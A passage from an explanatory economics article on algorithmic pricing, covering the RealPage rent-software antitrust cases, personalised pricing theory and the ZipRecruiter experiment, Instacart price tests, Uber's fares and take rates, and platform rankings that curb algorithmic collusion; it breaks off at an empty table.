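Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the extra markup at about $25 a month per apartment in 2019, or 1.4 percent of the average rent. RealPage's disclosures imply that 4.2 million apartments used its software. Multiplying the two gives about $1.25 billion a year, although the paper reports $1.5 billion. If YieldStar and LRO users had coordinated fully with each other, the markup would have been $53. Neither figure includes rent increases by landlords who didn't use the software but raised rents because their neighbours did.

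The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) uses a rougher method to try to separate the effect of coordination from the benefits of better pricing. It estimates that nearly one in four apartments in multifamily buildings used a RealPage algorithm. The Council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) takes two elasticities from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper, 4.79 for a single building and 1.93 for all buildings together, and draws a straight line between them according to the software's market share. At a share of 25 percent, the elasticity is 4.08. With costs unchanged, the standard markup formula then gives a rent nearly 5 percent above the competitive one, over three times Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate. Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate seems more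 reliable because it uses the actual alternatives to each building and counts coordination only between users of the same program.

An article published by PYMNTS, drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, argues that the effect should be small because a nearly full building has little room for tenants who leave a rival. Landlords who take few tenants from each other have less to gain from raising rents together. The article adds that a competing landlord may leave an apartment empty for a while in the hope of a better offer, so vacancies alone are weak evidence of coordination.

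Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are working on a stricter test in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*. Under this test, rents would count as evidence of collusion only if they were beyond the range that could arise in a competitive market under any pattern of shared information.

### RealPage in court

Tenants began suing RealPage and its clients in 2022, and the Justice Department sued in August 2024. According to the Justice Department, the software relied on competing landlords' confidential data and had features that limited rent cuts and aligned competitors' rents. RealPage also hosted meetings at which competing managers shared sensitive information. The department's complaint also accused RealPage of monopolisation, alleging that it had gathered so much landlord data that other vendors could compete only by making similar data-sharing agreements (Justice Department,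 2025).

RealPage's lawyer told ProPublica that its use of data had led to "lower rents, less vacancies, and more procompetitive effects". The 2009 figures partly support this, but the later ones do not. Prosecutors' most striking example is also weak evidence. ProPublica reports that one landlord raised rents by more than 25 percent within 11 months of adopting the software, but without a comparison with similar buildings, nobody can tell how much of the increase the software caused.

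RealPage and the department proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. Its terms bar the software from using competitors' nonpublic data to calculate rents. RealPage may train its models on nonpublic data only if the data is at least 12 months old, and may not model geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. It must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts or aligned clients' prices, and stop surveying landlords for sensitive information. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025) reports that a monitor will oversee RealPage for three years. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that the proposal, which needed a court's approval, included no financial penalty and no finding of wrongdoing.

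Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, called the settlement a sham. "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing," Hepner told Common Dreams. Economics supports part of this objection, because software that uses only public rents could still maximise its clients' joint profit. The department's summary of the terms does not mention whose profit the software may maximise, though the ban on features that align prices may cover some of that gap. The limits on data could also hurt tenants if they make the software slower to detect a local downturn.

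Other cases have continued. In early October 2026, the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* reported that a court had refused to dismiss the states' suit. The suit alleges that RealPage used several strategies to get managers to accept its recommendations automatically. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 2027 jury trial date in the District of Columbia.

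Tenants have received the most money from a separate class action in Tennessee, where a federal court approved settlements of nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). According to the settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the settling defendants deny wrongdoing and the court has not decided who is right. The fund covers seven years of leases but is less than a third of the overpayment that Calder-Wang and Kim's figures imply for 2019 alone.

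The Tennessee court had earlier made the tenants' case harder to prove by choosing the "rule of reason", under which plaintiffs must show that the conduct harmed competition. US courts treat ordinary price-fixing as illegal in itself. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that the landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly and had not handed over their pricing completely. The court also saw no means of enforcement. Other courts have disagreed about the right standard. The lack of direct contact seems a poor reason for leniency, since competitors that share a vendor don't need it.

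### Hotels, petrol and air fares

Hotel guests in Las Vegas have had less success than tenants. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, they sued a software company and several hotels on the Strip that used its room-rate recommendations. In August 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case. The hotels had bought their licences separately and could reject any recommendation, and the guests did not claim that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another. The court held that such licences did not restrain trade.

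Pooled confidential data is the clearest difference between *Gibson*, the hotel case, and RealPage. But the vendor in Harrington's model can make buyers worse off without its clients' confidential data or any agreement between them. Its software could be lawful under the reasoning in *Gibson*, at least if clients remained free to ignore it.

A suit filed in California in June 2026 looks more like the RealPage cases. Drivers accuse Marathon, Circle K, BP, Walmart and other fuel retailers of coordinating prices through software from the British company Kalibrate. Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices* reports the claim that the retailers shared confidential data and delegated their pricing decisions. ABC News' *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026) describes an alleged "restoration" tool that helps nearly all stations in an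 area raise prices sharply at the same time. According to the complaint, Kalibrate also warns users that undercutting rivals would start a "downward spiral".

If these allegations are true, the software not only makes prices follow demand but also raises the average price through joint increases. The complaint cites research that found increases of about 6 cents a gallon on average, and up to 30 cents where many stations use such software. The increase in German markets where both stations adopted software was equivalent to about 15 euro cents a gallon. None of these figures measures the effect of Kalibrate's software in California. The company did not respond to a request for comment when the suit was filed.

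Two ticket buyers sued Delta, United, American and other airlines in Seattle in November 2026. Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange* reports that they allege the airlines kept fares high by sharing confidential pricing information through a data hub run by the Airline Tariff Publishing Company. The alleged harm comes from the exchange of data, not from a common program that recommends fares. To show that the exchange raised fares, the buyers would have to separate the effect of coordination from the effect of better information. Calder-Wang and Kim tried to do this for rents, but they could compare users of rival programs, which the buyers cannot do.

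## Learning what each buyer will pay

The sellers described so far charge every buyer the same price at any one time. A seller that can estimate what each buyer is willing to pay can charge them different prices. This personalised pricing can raise profit even if all rivals compete fully and no vendor coordinates the market.

### From price tests to personal prices

A seller's sales records are a poor guide to what its customers would pay, because the seller has usually raised prices when demand was strong. It can avoid this problem with a randomised price test, in which it shows different prices to buyers chosen at random. If fewer people buy at the higher price, the price is almost certainly the reason.

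The seller then fits a model that links purchases to the price and to what it knows about each buyer. In a simple logit model, the chance that a buyer accepts a price p is

exp(a − b·p) / [1 + exp(a − b·p)],

where a measures how attractive the product is to that buyer and b how sensitive the buyer is to price. The model estimates both from the buyer's characteristics, so it can also be used for new customers. If serving one more customer costs nothing, the most profitable price for each buyer satisfies

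p = 1 / [b · (1 − chance of buying)].

Suppose a is 0 for everyone, while b is 0.01 for half of the buyers and 0.004 for the other half. The best single price is $229. With personal prices, the seller charges the first half $128 and the second half $320. Its profit rises by 13 percent, and total consumer surplus falls by 8 percent because the less price-sensitive buyers lose more than the others gain.

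### Why more information need not hurt buyers

When a seller learns more about what each buyer will pay, total consumer surplus can fall, but it does not have to. Suppose a seller has no costs and faces six buyers, two who value its product at 1, two at 2 and two at 3. Its best single price is 2, at which four buyers purchase and it earns 8, or 1.33 per buyer in the market. The two buyers who value the product at 3 each keep a surplus of 1, an average of 0.33 across all six. If the seller knew every buyer's value, it would charge each buyer that value, earn an average of 2 and leave buyers with no surplus.

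Now suppose the seller learns only which of two groups each buyer belongs to. One group contains both buyers with a value of 1, one with a value of 2 and one with a value of 3. A price of either 1 or 2 brings in 4 from this group, so the seller is willing to charge 1. The other group contains the remaining two buyers, with values of 2 and 3, and the best price there is 2. The seller again earns 8 in total. Everyone buys, and buyers keep 4 between them, twice as much as with a single price.

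*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) gives a general method for building such groups. The first group contains all the lowest-value buyers and the same fraction of every higher-value type, set so that the seller is just willing to charge the lowest price. In the example, that fraction is one half. The method then repeats this step with the remaining buyers until the group price reaches the best single price.

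Grouping can also do a lot of harm. With 18 buyers, six at each value, one group could contain six buyers with a value of 1, two with a value of 2 and four with a value of 3. The seller brings in 12 from this group at a price of 1, 2 or 3. If the seller picks 3, no buyer in the group keeps any surplus. The other six buyers can be grouped so that they keep none either.

| Average per buyer | Seller's profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
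|---|---|---|---|
| One price of 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Seller knows every value | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Best grouping for buyers | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Worst grouping | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 |

The main theorem is that for any outcome between these extremes, some grouping of buyers produces it. The only limits are that the seller earns at least what a single price would bring, buyers' surplus is not negative, and the total does not exceed what the market can produce. *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (Kuwahara, 2026) gives counterexamples to a related claim about sellers that randomise their prices within a group, but the groupings above do not rely on that claim. The best case for buyers is harder to reach when the seller offers several products. *The Limits of Multi-Product Price Discrimination* (Haghpanah and Siegel, 2021) proves that, for a given set of buyer types, this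 best case is always achievable only if the seller would want to offer just its best product in every market.

A seller that controls the data has no reason to choose the grouping that is best for buyers, because that grouping earns it the same 1.33 per buyer as having no data. If it can identify the two higher-value buyers in the first group, it will charge them 2 instead of 1 and raise its average profit to 1.67. If it can tell every buyer apart, it will earn the full 2. A data broker would also have no reason to offer the buyer-friendly grouping, since the seller would pay nothing for it but up to 0.67 per buyer for full information. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an internet company might release limited data for free if regulators pressed it to, or if helping consumers suited its long-term plans. Even then, buyers with the same value would pay different prices, which would give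 them a reason to misreport what they are willing to pay.

Real data, however, may be too coarse for the seller to charge each buyer their full value. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) give the example of six buyers who value a product at 1 to 6. A single price of 4 earns the seller 12 and leaves buyers a surplus of 3. If the seller can only separate the buyers into those with a value of 1, those with values of 2 or 3, and those with values of 4 or more, it charges the groups 1, 2 and 4. It then earns 17 and buyers keep a surplus of 4, so both sides gain from the data. Whether both gain in practice depends on the seller's data.

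### A field experiment at ZipRecruiter

Dubé and Misra tested personalised pricing at ZipRecruiter, a website that matches employers with job seekers. Small employers were paying $99 a month. In September 2015, 7,867 prospective customers each saw one of ten randomly assigned prices between $19 and $399. Twenty-four percent of those who saw $99 subscribed, as did 11 percent of those who saw $399.

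Each employer answered questions about its business and the job it wanted to fill before seeing a price. Dubé and Misra turned 12 of the answers into 133 variables and let each one affect both a and b in the logit model. They estimated the model with LASSO, a method that drops variables that add little to the prediction, and repeated the estimate 100 times with different random weights on the customers. For each employer, they chose the price with the highest expected revenue across all 100 versions. Revenue is close to profit here because an extra subscriber costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing.

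The best single price was $327. Personal prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, but ZipRecruiter's managers would not charge more than $499. In a second experiment that autumn, the company randomly assigned about 5,300 new prospects to a price of $99, a price of $249 or a personal price capped at $499.

| Dollars per prospective customer | Predicted revenue | Revenue in the second experiment | Estimated consumer surplus |
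|---|---|---|---|
| $99 for everyone | 25.09 | 22.57 | |
| $249 for everyone | | 37.79 | 105.35 |
| $327 for everyone | 39.01 | | 95.22 |
| Personal prices, capped at $499 | 42.21 | 41.59 | 93.28 |
| Personal prices, no cap | 46.57 | | 71.41 |

Most of the extra revenue came from raising the price for everyone. Moving from $99 to $249 raised revenue by 67 percent. Personal prices added another 10 percent, though that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069). ZipRecruiter raised its base price to $249 soon after the first experiment and kept it there for years.

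Compared with the best single price, uncapped personal prices would have increased revenue by 19 percent and cut consumer surplus by 25 percent. With the cap, revenue rose by 8 percent and consumer surplus fell by only 2 percent. The 25 percent figure is less certain because it relies on extrapolated demand for about a quarter of customers, whose uncapped prices were higher than any the experiment had tested.

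The personal price was below $327 for 63 percent of the prospective customers. This figure counts everyone who would have been shown a price, though only about one in eight would have subscribed. The median personal price was $277, however, so at least half of the employers would have faced a higher price than the $249 that ZipRecruiter actually adopted, and all of them would have faced more than the original $99.

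The employers who gained tended to be small companies hiring part-time staff, while larger companies offering good benefits tended to lose. Dubé and Misra point out that a society that cares enough about inequality might prefer personal prices even though they reduce total consumer surplus. In their calculations, a measure that gives moderately more weight to buyers with little surplus rises 1 percent without the cap.

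They also calculated what would happen if a law limited the data that ZipRecruiter could use. None of the 62 combinations of data they tried left buyers as well off in total as a single price of $327, and even the best reduced their surplus by 13 percent. But buyers did worse when ZipRecruiter could use only information about job benefits than when it could also use the type of company and the number of vacancies. A rule that removes some data without regard to how prices will change could therefore make buyers worse off.

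These results come from one company whose customers were businesses. An employer that lied about itself would have received less suitable job candidates, so it had a reason to answer truthfully. Shoppers often give up less when they hide their data by logging out or opening a new account. Dubé and Misra also did not model how rivals would respond.

### When rivals personalise their prices too

Competition can reverse the effect on buyers. *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) begins with an example from Thisse and Vives. Buyers are spread evenly along a line of length 1, with a seller at each end. The sellers have no costs, and each buyer loses 1 unit of value per unit of distance from the seller they buy from. If each seller must charge everyone the same price, both charge 1.

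If both sellers know where each buyer is, they compete for every buyer separately. A buyer who is 0.2 from the first seller and 0.8 from the second prefers the first by 0.6. The second seller cuts its price to zero, so the first can charge no more than 0.6. Only buyers at the ends of the line still pay 1, and the average price falls to 0.5.

Much the same happens in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues used. If both sellers knew exactly what each buyer would pay for either product, they would compete for each buyer separately. Compared with the competitive single price, consumer surplus would rise from 0.715 to 0.834 per potential buyer, and each seller's profit would fall from 0.223 to 0.171.

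Rhodes and Zhou show that the effect of personalised pricing depends on market coverage, the share of potential buyers who would buy at a single competitive price. If everyone would buy at that price, personalised pricing by all sellers benefits buyers as a whole and reduces profit, under a standard assumption about how preferences vary. Some buyers still lose, because those who strongly prefer one product usually pay more. Buyers who see two products as close substitutes usually pay less, even if they are rich.

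Personalised pricing can benefit sellers at buyers' expense when many people would not buy at a single price. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and buyers' values for the two products are independent and exponentially distributed with an average of 1, so low values are common and high ones rare. The competitive single price is 1, and 40 percent of buyers stay out of the market. With personalised pricing, everyone buys. The sellers' joint profit rises from 0.60 to 1.00 per potential buyer, and consumer surplus falls from 0.67 to 0.50. The average price paid is still 1, but the new buyers all value both products at less than 1, so total payments rise by more than the total value buyers get from the products.

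Buyers can lose even when coverage is higher than this. In simulations with two sellers and three other common distributions of values, buyers were worse off once about 18, 24 or 29 percent of them, depending on the distribution, would have bought nothing at a single price. Sellers gained once that share reached 11, 15 or 18 percent, so both sides gained between the two thresholds. More sellers tend to protect buyers, because more people then find a product they like enough to buy. The number needed varies widely. At one level of costs, buyers gained with three or more sellers under one distribution, but only with seven or more under another.

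Amazon knows far more about shoppers than the small sellers on its site do. Rhodes and Zhou find that when coverage is high, meaning most potential buyers make a purchase, buyers can do worse if only some sellers can personalise prices than if all or none can. A seller with data can use targeted low prices to win customers who would have been happier with a rival's product. Making that seller share its customer data, or stopping it from personalising, could then help buyers. However, the model assumes that informed sellers know exactly how much each buyer is willing to pay. Even with its full set of data, ZipRecruiter would have earned only 30 percent of the profit available from perfect knowledge.

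CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, more optimistically expects personalised pricing to look mostly like discounts for price-sensitive shoppers, many of whom have low incomes. The ZipRecruiter results support part of this, since smaller employers tended to pay less, but total consumer surplus fell. Sellers can also raise the regular price against which a discount is measured.

### What sellers are known to do

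In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered eight companies to provide information about "surveillance pricing", its term for prices based on data about individuals. Early staff findings from the FTC (2025) draw on documents from six of them, including Mastercard, McKinsey and the pricing software company Revionics. Together, the six had at least 250 clients, among them grocers, clothing shops and hardware stores.

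The tools can use a shopper's location, past purchases, abandoned shopping carts and mouse movements. Some recommend prices for whole groups of stores. Others choose who receives a discount, or which products appear first in search results. The staff describe how a pharmacy could withhold a promotion from regular customers because they would probably buy anyway. Several vendors claimed that their tools raised clients' revenue by 2 to 5 percent, and several claimed that margins rose by 1 to 4 percent. The margin gains could have come from lower costs.

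In the press release, Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, went further, saying that retailers "frequently" use personal information to set tailored prices. The staff findings show that retailers can buy tools capable of this, but not how often they use them that way. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner points out in *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) that the use cases in the staff paper are all hypothetical. The staff had not yet reached definitive conclusions about the effect on prices, and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative says that the Trump administration later shelved the investigation.

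Outsiders have difficulty studying personal prices, because companies can offer them as coupons sent by email or through an app. Rhodes and Zhou cite a 2014 study that found some form of personalisation on 9 of 16 shopping sites. They also cite Shiller's estimate that Netflix could have raised its profit by about 13 percent by using customers' web-browsing histories, but hardly at all by using demographic data alone. A shop that knows only a customer's age and address may therefore have little to gain from personal prices.

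The best-known recent test was of Instacart, a US grocery delivery platform. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), produced with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union, describes five sessions in September 2025. Volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items from the same store to their carts at the same time and sent in screenshots. Of 437 participants, 193 provided usable data.

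About 74 percent of the items had more than one price, and the highest price for those items averaged 13 percent above the lowest. A dozen eggs at one Safeway cost between $3.99 and $4.79. Totals for the same basket differed by about 7 percent. Some shoppers also saw the same sale price next to different crossed-out "original" prices, so the discount looked larger to some than to others.

A shopper who learns that a neighbour paid less cannot tell whether the seller was testing prices at random or personalising them using information about each shopper. The researchers found no significant link between prices and age, income, race, gender or past use of Instacart. Instacart told them that it assigned shoppers to price groups at random and used no personal data. The findings are consistent with that statement, but a sample of 193 could miss a small effect, and the researchers could not check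 every characteristic that a seller might use.

The volunteers therefore probably saw something closer to ZipRecruiter's first experiment than to its second. Random tests like these can still hurt buyers later by showing a retailer which prices it can raise. Instacart, which acquired its testing software when it bought Eversight in 2022, advertised that the software could raise a store's sales by 1 to 3 percent and its incremental margins by 2 to 5 percent.

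Groundwork Collaborative estimates that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, which is 7 percent of Instacart's figure for annual grocery spending ($17,424). The estimate roughly compares a household that always sees the most expensive basket with one that always sees the cheapest. If Instacart regularly reassigned shoppers at random, much of the difference would even out over a year. The tests measured only how far prices varied, so they cannot show whether the average shopper paid more than before.

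Instacart ended the programme on 22 December 2025, according to Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) links the decision to public anger, an FTC investigation and pressure from Congress. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* adds that the company stopped offering retailers the technology for such tests. Separately, Instacart had told the researchers that food brands advertising on its platform may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide on discounts and promotions. This is much closer to personalised pricing than the random tests were.

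## Platforms that set prices, match users or rank sellers

Uber sets both the rider's fare and the driver's pay, so it can gain by learning the most riders will pay and the least drivers will accept. A shop can also learn what each customer will pay, but it still has to pay its suppliers' prices. Amazon lets independent sellers set their own prices but decides which sellers a shopper sees first. Both kinds of platform can take a share of the surplus that buyers and sellers could not take from each other.

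### How Uber prices a ride

Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes how its software handles trips in the United States. The software forecasts demand in small areas of each city. When a rider enters a destination, it combines these forecasts with the expected time, distance and traffic to quote a fixed fare. If the rider accepts, the software offers the trip to a driver chosen to reduce waiting across the whole area, who is not always the nearest. In most cities the driver sees the pay, where the trip starts and ends, and the expected time, and can decline. Uber keeps the difference between the fare and the driver's pay, and uses it to cover insurance and other costs.

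Uber used to pay drivers a fixed share of the fare, but it now calculates the fare and the driver's pay separately. Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) explains that the company sets the fare before the rider requests the trip, whereas the driver's pay depends partly on the distance to the pick-up point. Uber's share of the fare, or take rate, would therefore vary from trip to trip even if Uber did not try to find out what riders or drivers would accept.

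A platform also learns about people's limits each time they accept or refuse an offer. If a rider's maximum fare for a trip lay between $0 and $60 and never changed, six well-chosen quotes would locate it to within a dollar, because each answer halves the remaining range. Real limits are harder to infer because they change with the weather and the rider's plans, and because riders and drivers can turn down acceptable offers in the hope of better ones.

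### What it is worth to know both sides

Suppose a platform matches one rider with one driver for each request. The most the rider will pay is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $60, and so is the least the driver will accept. The platform quotes the rider a fare and the driver an amount of pay, and the trip takes place only if both accept.

A platform that knows only these ranges earns the most by charging riders $40 and paying drivers $20. One rider in three accepts, and so does one driver in three, so it earns $20 on one request in nine. If it knows the rider's maximum fare v but not the driver's minimum, it charges the rider v and offers the driver v/2. If it knows both limits, it charges the rider's maximum, pays the driver's minimum and keeps the difference.

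| What the platform knows | Platform | Riders | Drivers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two ranges | $2.22 | $1.11 | $1.11 | $4.44 |
| Whether each limit is above or below $30 | $2.78 | $1.39 | $1.39 | $5.56 |
| Each rider's maximum fare | $5.00 | $0 | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| Each rider's maximum and each driver's minimum | $10.00 | $0 | $0 | $10.00 |

The figures are averages per request. A driver who quoted fares directly, knowing only their own minimum, would earn $5.00 and leave the rider $2.50. The fully informed platform earns twice as much as that driver and leaves the driver and rider nothing. But rough information helps the platform, driver and rider, because more of the worthwhile trips take place. As with the personal prices in the last section, the harm depends on how precise the data is.

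Riders and drivers keep more of the gains from a trip when they have other options. If a rider would pay up to $40 and a driver would accept $16, a platform that knows this and has no rival can keep nearly all of the $24 difference. If the rider can get an equally good taxi for $30 and the driver can earn $20 on another app, the platform can keep at most $10. The rider then gains $10 and the driver $4.

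A second platform with the same information may help only one side. If riders compare the two apps but each driver works for only one, competition pushes fares down towards $16 and riders get most of the gain. If drivers compare and riders don't, competition pushes pay up towards $40. Uber says in its report that many drivers keep several apps open at once, which its contracts allow.

Uber denies that its practices resemble those in the bottom row of the table. It says that it uses personal data to target discounts but not to set fares. Its published principles on personal data cover what consumers pay but not what drivers are offered.

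Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) tested fares with 174 volunteers, who checked the same routes at nearly the same time. Over 30 routes, the median difference between the lowest and highest groups of prices was 42.4 percent. At 8:26 one evening, 37 volunteers recorded Lyft's price for a five-mile ride in Atlanta. Before discounts, most saw a price of about $12.93 or $14.99. After discounts, prices ranged from $2.28 to $14.99.

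Uber replied that fares can change within seconds, and that over 80 percent of the undiscounted fares it was shown were within 5 percent of the median. This is consistent with the large differences Consumer Reports found, because discounts caused much of the spread. Consumer Reports does not dispute the companies' statement that they leave personal data out of the basic fare, but a personal discount on a common fare has much the same effect on the rider as a personal price.

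### Who gains from surge pricing

Surge pricing raises fares for a short time where requests outnumber free drivers. It does more than extract money from riders, because it also prevents a problem that *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (Castillo and Weyl, 2016) analyses. When few drivers are free, the software has to send them to distant riders. If a typical ride takes 15 minutes, a driver who needs 5 minutes to reach each rider can complete three rides an hour, but one who needs 25 minutes can complete only one and a half. Each driver then serves fewer people just when demand is highest, which makes the shortage worse. A higher fare reduces requests enough to keep some drivers free nearby.

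In *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, Castillo (2025) used Uber's data to estimate the effects of surge pricing compared with a uniform price that Uber chooses but doesn't adjust to short-term conditions. For every $100 that riders spend, surge pricing makes riders $3.57 better off and drivers $0.98 worse off, and it lowers Uber's current profit by $0.50. Riders at every income level gain, and drivers who work long hours lose the most.

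Castillo's 2020 draft of *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* explains why surge pricing affects riders and drivers so differently. It saves time for both, but riders in a hurry value a minute more than drivers do. It also gives scarce rides to the people who want them most, which doesn't benefit drivers. Because fares can rise when rides are scarce, Uber can set them lower the rest of the time. With a uniform price, Uber would need a higher average fare to avoid shortages, and drivers would receive part of the increase.

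A Chinese study, which its researchers describe in the South China Morning Post's *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?*, also found that full-time drivers lost, earning 7.8 percent less a week after surge pricing began. Total revenue rose by 13.7 percent, but the number of drivers rose by 20 percent, so revenue per driver fell by about 5 percent.

Castillo's data come from Houston in March and April 2017, when Uber had no large rival there. Even so, Castillo found in the 2020 draft that Uber's fares were well below the level that would have maximised its short-run profit, and close to the level at which riders gained the most. Castillo attributes this to Uber giving up profit to keep customers. A platform with that aim may raise fares once it has the customers, so the result does not show that a ride-hailing monopoly is harmless.

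Older evidence points to large gains for riders. *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (Cohen, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) draws on almost 50 million observations from Uber. The surge algorithm rounded its multiplier, so two riders in nearly identical conditions could see noticeably different fares. The researchers estimated demand by comparing how many requested a ride on either side of a rounding point. They put the consumer surplus from UberX, Uber's standard service, at $2.9 billion in four US cities in 2015. That was $1.60 for every dollar riders spent, according to the survey *Ride Hailing and Urban Transportation*.

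These figures compare UberX with having no UberX. They measure how much surplus riders had in 2015, and so how much a platform could later take, but not how much riders keep under Uber's current pricing system.

### How much of the fare Uber keeps

British drivers can't easily track the split because Uber stopped showing them what each passenger had paid. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses records that 258 UK drivers requested under data protection law, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber had taken a fixed 20 percent of the fare, and later 25 percent. In early 2023 it began to introduce "dynamic" pricing, under which fares and pay vary independently.

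| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's take rate, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's take rate, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Pay per hour, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Fare minus driver's pay, per hour on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures, which Binns and colleagues adjusted for inflation, cover the year before and the year after the change. Uber kept more than half of the fare on some trips and paid the driver more than the passenger had paid on others.

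The unchanged mean supports Uber's statement that its cut has been stable, but an average over trips hides the fact that Uber's take rate was higher on more expensive trips. If Uber keeps 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare, its average take rate is 25 percent, but it keeps £17 out of £50, or 34 percent. The money Uber kept per hour could therefore rise by 38 percent while the mean take rate stayed the same. Part of that rise probably reflects inflation, since Binns and colleagues do not mention adjusting for it. The earlier period, from January 2020 to February 2022, also includes the pandemic.

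Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change. Drivers' experience also became less useful. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay very badly, while one trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well. Drivers had to relearn which trips were worth taking, while Uber knew both the old and new prices.

Binns and colleagues say that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, because demand and the number of drivers also changed. The drivers in their study had volunteered through an organisation that campaigns for gig workers, and may have had more complaints than most. These factors less easily explain the changes in the take rate, because a fixed 25 percent rule would have prevented them.

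American estimates of the take rate are higher and more disputed. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School found that Uber's share of fares rose from 32 percent in 2022 to 42 percent by the end of 2024, according to Consumer Reports. Business Insider's *Uber's Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026) describes a newer analysis by Sherman of about 50,000 trips by three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa. About a decade ago, Uber kept no more than 20 percent of these drivers' fares, and their pay moved in step with what riders paid. Driver pay and rider fares began to diverge in 2019, and diverged much faster from 2022, when Uber introduced upfront pricing. Uber's share passed 50 percent in some cities in 2026.

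Uber says its US take rate has for years been around 20 percent after insurance. Insurance explains some of the disagreement. By Uber's figures, it made up 17 percent of the average fare in Florida and 15 percent in Texas in December 2025. Adding these to 20 percent gives 35 to 37 percent, not far from Sherman's estimate for 2024 but well short of 50. The remaining difference could come from other fees, different definitions of the fare or the choice of drivers. Data from three drivers can show how the split changed on their own trips, but three is far too few to establish a national average.

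Consumer Reports also compared riders' and drivers' receipts in Portland, Oregon, and found that Uber and Lyft kept between 43 and 49.5 percent. Uber objects that the riders and drivers were standing next to each other, so the drivers earned almost nothing for travelling to the pick-up point. That is a fair criticism of the figure, but it would not apply to Sherman's records of ordinary trips.

Some recent evidence is better for drivers. Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* (2026) puts average gross pay at $15.78 a trip, up 7.6 percent from a year earlier and above the 2021 peak for the first time. If these figures are not adjusted for inflation, the pay from a trip still buys less than it did in 2021.

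In February 2024, Lyft limited its own share of fares in some cities by guaranteeing drivers at least 70 percent of what riders paid each week, after external fees. It also began showing them how it divided each fare. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) used data on 47 million rides to compare a large market that received the policy immediately with two neighbouring markets that received it three months later. Under the policy, drivers worked between 8.6 and 33.3 percent more hours for Lyft, depending on the method, and earned more per hour. The study found no loss to riders or to Lyft.

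Some of those extra hours may have come from Uber. Preliminary results suggest that drivers who also used other apps responded more strongly. If every platform offered the same guarantee, none would attract drivers from the others, so each would gain less. The experiment is therefore good evidence that competition for drivers can limit the take rate, but weaker evidence that a monopoly platform would choose to limit it.

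### Steering buyers towards cheaper sellers

Platforms that leave pricing to their sellers can still influence it through their rankings. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) asked whether a platform could use its ranking to stop Q-learning sellers from keeping prices high. They tested a simple rule that shows buyers the sellers with the lowest current prices, and more complex rules that also depend on past prices.

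Suppose the platform in the two-seller market from the first section shows each buyer only the cheaper seller. A seller that undercuts its rival wins every sale, so competition in a single round pushes the price down to the unit cost of 1. Buyers lose the choice between two products, but the lower price more than makes up for it.

Sellers can get around the simple rule by taking turns. One charges 1.80, the most profitable price for a seller alone on the page, while its rival charges more, and they swap in the next round. Each earns an average of 0.276 a round, compared with 0.223 when both are shown and compete. If any undercutting would bring the price down to cost for good, sellers do better by taking turns than by undercutting at any discount factor above 0.62. Buyers are worse off than if they saw both products at the monopoly price.

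A rule that favors the seller already on show can break this pattern. Suppose that seller keeps its place until it raises its price or its rival undercuts it by more than 0.27. It can now stay when its turn ends. Even if the rival responds by charging 1 forever, the seller on show can keep its place at 1.27 and earn 0.256 a round. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying is worth 5.42 and continuing to take turns is worth 5.38, so the turn-taking breaks down.

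| What buyers see | Price they pay | Consumer surplus | Sellers' average profits |
|---|---|---|---|
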